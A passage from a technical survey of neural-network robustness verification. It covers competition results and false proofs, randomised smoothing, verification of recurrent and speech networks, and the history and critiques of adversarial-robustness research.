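The results for VGG16 support the same conclusion. Four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 claims, although it has far more weights than the other networks in the table. The claims range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes. Eighteen claims with hand-picked amounts of change are weak evidence of VGG16's certified accuracy on ImageNet. Measuring that would require applying the same limit to thousands of images.

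The overall share of problems solved depends heavily on which ones people submit. Participants vote on the benchmarks for the regular track, and the winning team proposed several of them, including those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN, which should make them easier for tools in the same family to verify. However, to make the benchmark harder, the team removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

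No tool proved any of the 45 claims about the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to 1 and −1. The networks with the two larger input sizes reached 95% and 96% accuracy on German signs, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the claims.

Vibecheck came second overall, solving 3,108 regular problems without a penalty. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

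### When a verifier is wrong

Tools earn 10 points for each correct answer and lose 150 for each wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers in the regular track: Agate gave 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

These totals include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. On the benchmark with sentences, Agate received 661 penalties, and the best tools found valid counterexamples to 662 of the claims. Agate therefore probably detected nearly all of these failures but gave invalid counterexamples for them. A false proof is much worse for a user than an invalid counterexample, because the user would then trust a network that fails.

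False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they generally count a "proved" answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for violations near the most extreme outputs. If it finds none, it may report the property as proved, although its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". It earned full marks on one benchmark, where 20 of its answers were proofs of this kind.

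The vision transformer results raise a similar doubt. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark excludes images on which a strong attack succeeded, and no tool found a counterexample for any of the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same perfect score. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but its wrong answers on two other benchmarks are a good reason to wait for independent confirmation.

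Some benchmarks test for false proofs directly. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. Another benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. SuperSimple got 14 of the 100 problems in that benchmark wrong.

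Because of rounding, an input very close to a boundary can break a property in one program and satisfy it in another that adds the same numbers in a different order. In 2026, the organisers ran all counterexamples through one fixed version of the software. A tool kept its points if its counterexample's outputs missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample could not be used to penalise another tool's proof.

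A more ambitious remedy is to prove the verifier itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports flaws in the design and code of earlier certifiers and presents a certifier for fully connected ReLU networks that is formally proved correct. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to output their proofs.

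### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing works for any network design because it only has to run the network many times, whereas bound propagation has to follow every layer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard guarantee for randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every input value, and it repeats this to make many noisy copies of the image. The smoothed classifier answers with the label that the network gives most often. If this label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change with an L2 norm below

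R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The formula holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the share of copies labelled A changes little, even if the network is very irregular. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the change separates the copies labelled A from the rest. With pA = 0.9, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the image. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where label A has a probability of one half.

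Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower confidence limit for pA and took pB to be at most 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). An unlucky sample can make the limit invalid, but the probability of this is at most 0.1%. If the limit is valid, no attack within the radius can succeed.

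Sampling also limits the radius the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. Increasing σ would allow a larger radius, but more noise makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The network inside it may still have adversarial examples close to the image, and the protection requires running that network on many noisy copies for each answer.

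On ImageNet, the 2019 method had a certified top-1 accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy of an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. For comparison, the seven AlexNet networks together had a top-1 accuracy of about 63% on unaltered validation images in 2012.

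A radius of 0.5 is still small for images of this size. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, such a change alters each by a third of a brightness level. The changes that made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches were about five times as large. The 71% is also not comparable with the certified accuracies for CIFAR-10, which assume a separate limit on the change to each value.

### Gates and time steps

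A verifier can unroll a recurrent network and bound it layer by layer, but the bounds tend to be much looser. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the multiplications in an LSTM as the main difficulty. For example, an LSTM multiplies its output gate by the tanh of its memory cell, and both depend on the input.

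Suppose a gate g ranges from 0 to 1 and a value v from −1 to 1. Their product forms a curved surface over a rectangle, and the verifier must bound this surface with one plane above and another below. The upper plane must be at least 1 where g = 1 and v = 1, and at least 0 where g = 0 and v = −1. Halfway between these points, at g = 0.5 and v = 0, it must therefore be at least 0.5. By the same argument, the lower plane can be at most −0.5 there. At this point, the product is 0, but the planes allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, the widest gap between the bounds is half as large.

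Splitting is also less effective for a product of two varying numbers than for a ReLU. Once a verifier fixes the phase of a ReLU, its bound is exact. The product stays curved on every smaller rectangle, so more splits tighten the bounding planes but never make them exact.

Both problems get worse from frame to frame, because the network feeds each hidden state, with its uncertainty, into all the gates at the next frame. If the uncertainty grew by 10% per frame, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 frames, or one second of speech. A trained LSTM might keep it from growing that fast, but the verifier still has to track it through every frame.

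In 2019, Ching-Yun Ko and colleagues published POPQORN, a verifier for recurrent networks. It bounds each non-linear step with linear functions and works back from the output to the first layer. According to Lin and colleagues, it was the first verifier to apply linear bounds to recurrent networks in this way, but it can handle only a limited number of neurons and its bounds may be too loose.

Wonryong Ryou and colleagues developed a tighter method, Prover, in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). It samples points on the curved surface and uses linear programming to find the upper and lower planes with the smallest total distance from these points. A plane might still cut through the surface between the samples and make the bound invalid, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane where necessary.

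Prover computes its two planes separately, while DeepPrism, a verifier from Lin and colleagues, computes them together to keep the volume and surface area of the solid between them small. Computing them together requires one linear program instead of two. They report that DeepPrism outperforms earlier verifiers on four datasets of images, speech and text.

### One word at a time

Ryou and colleagues presented Prover's speech experiments as the first certification of a recurrent network for a non-trivial use. The networks classified short recordings of single spoken digits or command words. Their inputs are coefficients computed from the waveform, so Prover also bounds the steps of that computation. Its proofs therefore cover changes to the recording itself, which is what an attacker would alter.

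In the task that Lin and colleagues call speech recognition, they also verify that a single correct label keeps the highest probability. For a spoken digit, a verifier has to rule out nine other labels. A recogniser like Deep Speech gives probabilities for 29 symbols in each frame. Proving that the most probable symbol stays the same in every frame would take 28 comparisons per frame, or 14,000 for a five-second recording at 100 frames per second. This proof would be stricter than necessary, since CTC allows a letter to move to a neighbouring frame without changing the transcript. But proving only that the transcript stays the same requires considering many alignments at once, and a beam search with a language model adds further steps to verify.

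Smoothing avoids the problem with gates but is difficult to apply to whole sentences. Suppose a recording has 70 characters, each of which is transcribed the same way in 99% of noisy copies, independently of the others. The whole transcript is the same in only 49% of copies. The simplified formula requires more than half, so it gives no guarantee.

Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj adapted smoothing to full transcripts in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021). They reduced the noise with speech enhancement and combined the transcripts of the noisy copies by voting on words instead of whole sentences. Their strongest version resisted every inaudible-noise attack they tried. Like the evidence for adversarial training, this result comes from testing attacks and does not prove that the transcript cannot change.

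None of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves speech or a recurrent network, although several of the tools support recurrent layers. The closest match to current speech recognisers, which use attention, is the vision transformers, but these have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. Deep Speech 2 had about 100 million weights in 2015.

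## Did these milestones establish the need for robustness analysis?

These milestones established part of the need for robustness analysis. Engineers who wanted to put neural networks into aircraft needed proof for reasons unrelated to photographs, and speech researchers had worked on noisy recordings long before 2012. The image results of 2012 and 2013 made robustness analysis urgent for cameras and cars, and gave researchers a property precise enough to prove. That property concerns very small changes to an input, and several researchers have since argued that other kinds of failure matter more in practice.

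### What the early papers cited

Accounts of why robustness analysis is needed usually move from machine learning's successes to its failures, and then to safety. Urban's university lecture slides, *Static Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020), list object recognition, image classification and speech recognition as achievements of machine learning, then turn to self-driving cars. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) still opens with image recognition, then discusses safety-critical uses and presents verification as a way to make networks behave as intended when their inputs change slightly.

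The first two steps date from the discovery of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues began their 2013 paper with the success of deep networks in speech and vision and then reported two "counter-intuitive properties" of these networks, but their introduction does not mention safety.

Verification papers added the third step from 2016 on. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer and a test error of 4.2%, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) replaced the search for the worst violation of a property with an easier problem whose answer can overestimate that violation but never underestimate it. The table compares the introductions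 of these two papers with those of four papers from earlier sections.

| Introduction | Successes cited | Failures cited | Reason given for wanting proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Image classification (a 2015 review of deep learning) | Misclassified images (Biggio and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues) | Self-driving cars |
| Katz and colleagues | Speech recognition (Hinton and colleagues), image classification (AlexNet), games | Wrong behaviour after slight perturbations | Aircraft collision avoidance, self-driving cars |
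| Ehlers | Classification in general (an overview of deep learning), sketch recognition | None | Safety of systems that nobody can fully specify |
| Wong and Kolter | None | Adversarial examples (Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues), broken defences | A single error can be very costly |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Object recognition (2015), speech recognition (2016), Go (2016) | Adversarial examples (Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues), broken defences | Ending the contest between attacks and defences |
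| Dvijotham and colleagues | Prediction in general (AlexNet, a 2016 textbook) | Adversarial examples (Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner) | Safety-critical uses, misleading results from weak attacks |

Only two of the six introductions cite AlexNet, and only two cite any work on speech. For speech, the Reluplex introduction cites the 2012 article on hybrid systems. None of the six cites the 2013 to 2015 papers on end-to-end speech recognition with recurrent networks. Ehlers mentions adversarial perturbations only when describing another group's tool.

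Papers on two other early verifiers begin with safety. The *AI2* poster abstract (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) opens with the danger of adversarial examples in safety-critical systems. In it, Gehr and colleagues stress that attacks can work on physical objects and on networks whose weights the attacker cannot see. Their tool was an early attempt to analyse convolutional networks soundly, and they called it the first sound analyser that could scale to realistic networks. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) opens with the arrival of neural networks in autonomous driving.

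For the three papers whose introductions dwell on attacks, the more immediate motivation was probably the failure of defences between 2016 and 2018, several years after AlexNet's win. Wong and Kolter describe a virtual "arms race" and give a case from 2017, when one group argued that adversarial examples were no concern in realistic settings, where the viewing angle and distance vary, and another group then built examples that worked despite this variation. Dvijotham and colleagues cite work by Athalye's group as evidence that testing against weak attacks can lead to wrong conclusions.

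A citation shows the motive a researcher stated, which may differ from the true cause. People often cite a well-known paper because readers expect it. Raghunathan and colleagues, for example, credit the 2013 paper with first proposing a limit on the L-infinity norm, although Szegedy's group measured changes by their L2 norm. This harmless mistake suggests that the paper had already become a standard reference for the whole subject.

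### Reasons that did not depend on images or speech

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verifier is older than all these milestones, so the milestones cannot have started the field. The designers of aircraft collision avoidance networks also needed to know that no encounter, however unlikely, would produce dangerous advice, and most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked concern such encounters. This need would have existed even if every image classifier had been perfectly stable.

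The aviation and car industries had required evidence of this kind for years. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues trace the general standard for safety-related electronics to about 1998. Its counterpart for cars is ISO 26262, and the main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. All three were written for programs whose rules a person wrote, but a neural network learns its rules from data.

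DO-178C requires engineers to test all the conditions in a program that contribute to a decision, a requirement poorly matched to neural networks. The program that runs a ReLU network repeats the same multiplications and a single comparison with zero, so a few inputs can exercise every branch of the code. Testing with those inputs reveals very little about the weights, which determine what the network does.

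Tambon and colleagues found 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 on subjects they considered relevant to certification, and keywords related to certification became common only after 2017. That timing fits the view that the success of deep learning drew safety engineers' attention to the question. But the search covered mainly transport and began in 2015, so it could not have found earlier interest.

Accidental failures, which require no attacker, were another motive for robustness analysis. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* points to networks that fail under "minor adversarial or even accidental perturbations" and cites a crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as a sign of the possible consequences.

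### Robust speech recognition before 2013

In speech research, "robust" had long meant accurate in noise. Graves and colleagues cite two 2012 papers with "robust ASR" (automatic speech recognition) in their titles, but they cite them for combining recurrent networks with hidden Markov models and do not discuss noise. In one, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues tested recurrent networks on noise that differed from the training noise. In the other, Andrew Maas and colleagues trained a recurrent network to turn noisy speech features into clean ones.

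Both groups used Aurora-2, a collection of spoken digits with recorded noise added at controlled levels. It dates from 2000, so speech researchers had a common robustness test more than a decade before Szegedy's group began altering photographs. If the argument for robustness analysis is only that networks can fail when their input changes, speech researchers already knew that.

However, the noise in Aurora-2, like the noise in Baidu's later tests, does not depend on the recogniser. Noise research had shown that recognisers needed to be robust on average, but it gave no reason to prove anything about every possible sound.

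### What the image results added

In 2010, few people would have used an image classifier to steer a car, so a fault in one would have concerned mostly researchers. Greater accuracy made such uses plausible. Huang and colleagues go directly from the success of image classifiers to their use in self-driving cars, and Ehlers does much the same.

It also mattered that Szegedy's group demonstrated the failure on AlexNet, the field's leading design. Readers could have expected better networks to remove a failure shown only on a weak one. Because the attack worked on AlexNet, and on every photograph the group tried, it was hard to argue that higher test accuracy would solve the problem. This result is the best evidence for the usual view that these milestones established the need for robustness analysis.

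Adversarial examples also gave verification a specification for images, which it had lacked. A verifier needs an exact statement of correct behaviour. For the aircraft networks, engineers could write one in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Ehlers points out that nobody can write down what distinguishes a 2 from a 7 in every common handwriting, which is why people train networks for the task. Local robustness avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the label stay the same for images close to one particular 2.

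Dvijotham and colleagues write the general problem as

output(x) ∈ S_out for every x ∈ S_in(x₀),

where S_in(x₀) is a set of inputs related to a chosen input x₀ and S_out is the set of acceptable outputs. For an image classifier, S_in usually contains everything within a distance ε of the photograph, and S_out contains the outputs in which the correct label has a higher score than some other label. A verifier repeats the check for each of the other labels.

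The same form covers properties unrelated to attacks. One of Dvijotham's examples is the requirement that a network's output never fall when an input rises. A bank might require this of a network that scores loan applications, so that a higher income could never lower an applicant's score. Here S_in contains every application whose values are the same as or higher than the original's, and these applications can be very far from the original in any norm.

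The image results therefore seem to have influenced how researchers stated the problem more than whether it arose. Anyone with photographs, a norm and a number ε could state thousands of claims about a classifier without knowing anything about applications such as cars or medicine. This made robustness convenient for comparing verifiers, which may explain part of its popularity.

### Failures that need no attacker

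Small perturbations are only one of the things that can make an image classifier unreliable. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which tests how well classifiers work on pictures with ordinary damage. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions do not depend on the network being tested, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on them.

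AlexNet serves as the yardstick. For each corruption, the score of a network is

(sum of its errors at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's errors at the same severities),

and the final score is the average over all 15. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a design from 2015, scored 76.7%. On undamaged images its top-1 error was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for the copy of AlexNet in the test.

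A network that makes fewer errors on clean images will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too, so a lower error on corrupted images doesn't by itself show greater robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each corruption adds to a network's error. In an invented example, fog raises AlexNet's error from 43% to 80% and a newer network's from 24% to 61%. The newer network's error in fog is 76% of AlexNet's (61/80), but fog adds 37 points to both, so they are equally fragile on the second measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change on this measure between AlexNet and the ResNet designs, despite several years of rising accuracy.

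Image classifiers can lose accuracy even on undamaged photographs. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested classifiers on new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets that were not designed to be difficult. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set, now known as ImageNetV2, and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set.

A typical robustness certificate doesn't cover failures caused by brightness changes or new photographs. Brightening a whole image by a tenth of the pixel range changes each pixel by about 25 levels, three times the 8-level limit that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. A new photograph of the same dog differs from the original by much more. A network could therefore have perfect certified accuracy at 8 levels and still lose many points of accuracy on ImageNetV2.

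Errors under random noise are nevertheless connected to adversarial examples, as Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues described in 2019 using the geometry that also underlies randomised smoothing. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each value. If the boundary between the labels is roughly flat, it lies 2.33 standard deviations from the image, at an L2 distance of 0.23. For an input of AlexNet's size, the noise has a typical L2 length of about 39, because it is spread over 150,528 values. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 170 times smaller than the noise.

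Ford's group found that real image networks roughly follow this pattern. This suggests that an adversarial example is often the nearest part of an ordinary region of errors, and that a classifier with no errors close to its inputs would also need to be very accurate on images with random noise. Small perturbations are therefore more relevant to everyday reliability, at least for random noise, though the argument applies less directly to fog or a new camera.

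### Would an attacker make a small change?

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who study adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three colleagues argued that most papers on defences dealt with toy problems unrelated to any specific security concern. Goodfellow had co-written the 2013 paper.

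They asked what a real attacker can do and wants to achieve. A limit on the size of the change to an input makes sense only if somebody would notice a larger one. Someone who uploads a banned video has to keep it watchable, but may add a border, crop it or change its colours, because viewers do not have the original to compare. A spammer can write a new message. An attacker who may choose any input can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong.

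Traffic signs are a common example in the verification papers. Huang and colleagues searched for about 20 minutes and found a slightly altered stop sign that their network classified as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. This is a real fault in the network, but it is less convincing as a threat to traffic, since a vandal could cover the sign or knock it over, and human drivers would then miss the sign too.

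Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made a related argument from practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). They report that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defences in research papers. In one of their case studies, phishing pages got past a machine-learning detector with tricks such as blurring or partly hiding a company's logo, which require no mathematics or access to the detector's weights.

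Companies can only study the attacks they discover, so this evidence would miss a careful attacker who left no visible trace. But simple methods take little effort, and as long as they work, few attackers have a reason to try anything harder. The situation was similar for language models in 2025, since the best attacks that Rando and colleagues described came from people working by hand.

### The case for studying the worst case anyway

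One reply is that robustness analysis also serves purposes other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives two further reasons to search for the worst input: to learn how a system might fail in rare conditions, and to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. For these purposes, an attack is a way of testing the system. A harmful input may arise by chance in rare conditions, and a random sample of test images would probably not include it. Dvijotham and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy on held-out data is too weak a test where safety is critical.

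Raghunathan and colleagues defend the norm limit on narrower grounds, as a proxy for changes that people cannot see. They add that nobody knew how to build a classifier that was both accurate and robust even for this proxy. The certified accuracies of 2026 suggest that this is still largely true.

The strength of that defence depends on which inputs an attacker can use. A network that fails on small changes also fails against an attacker who can make both small and large ones. This does not imply that it fails against an attacker who can only hold a printed picture in front of a camera, since the exact pixel values may never reach the network. A proof that the network withstands small changes does not show that it is robust against either attacker, because the proof does not cover larger changes.

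*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that attackers can bypass certified defences with changes outside the norm limit or with images from a generative model, and that the defences protect only regions close to the training data. Such attacks do not refute a proof, a point that reviews sometimes blur. A valid certificate for an image holds wherever the image comes from, but certification may succeed on far fewer unfamiliar images. The criticism is fair when applied to people who read "certified" as "safe".

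Researchers can also replace the limit with one closer to the failure that worries a user. Huang and colleagues wanted to cover scratches, camera angles and changes of light, though their experiments altered individual values inside the network. Singh and colleagues proved, for the first time by their account, that a network's answer stayed the same when an image was rotated by any angle within a range. A small rotation can be a large change in both common norms, but a single number, the angle, describes it. A verifier can therefore divide the range of angles into short intervals, bound the value of every pixel within each interval, and check the intervals one after another.

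Fog is harder to describe in this way, although a simulation with a few adjustable parameters might work. The new photographs in ImageNetV2 have no such description. A verifier would need a formula for the set of all pictures of a dog, and people trained networks on examples because they had no such formula.
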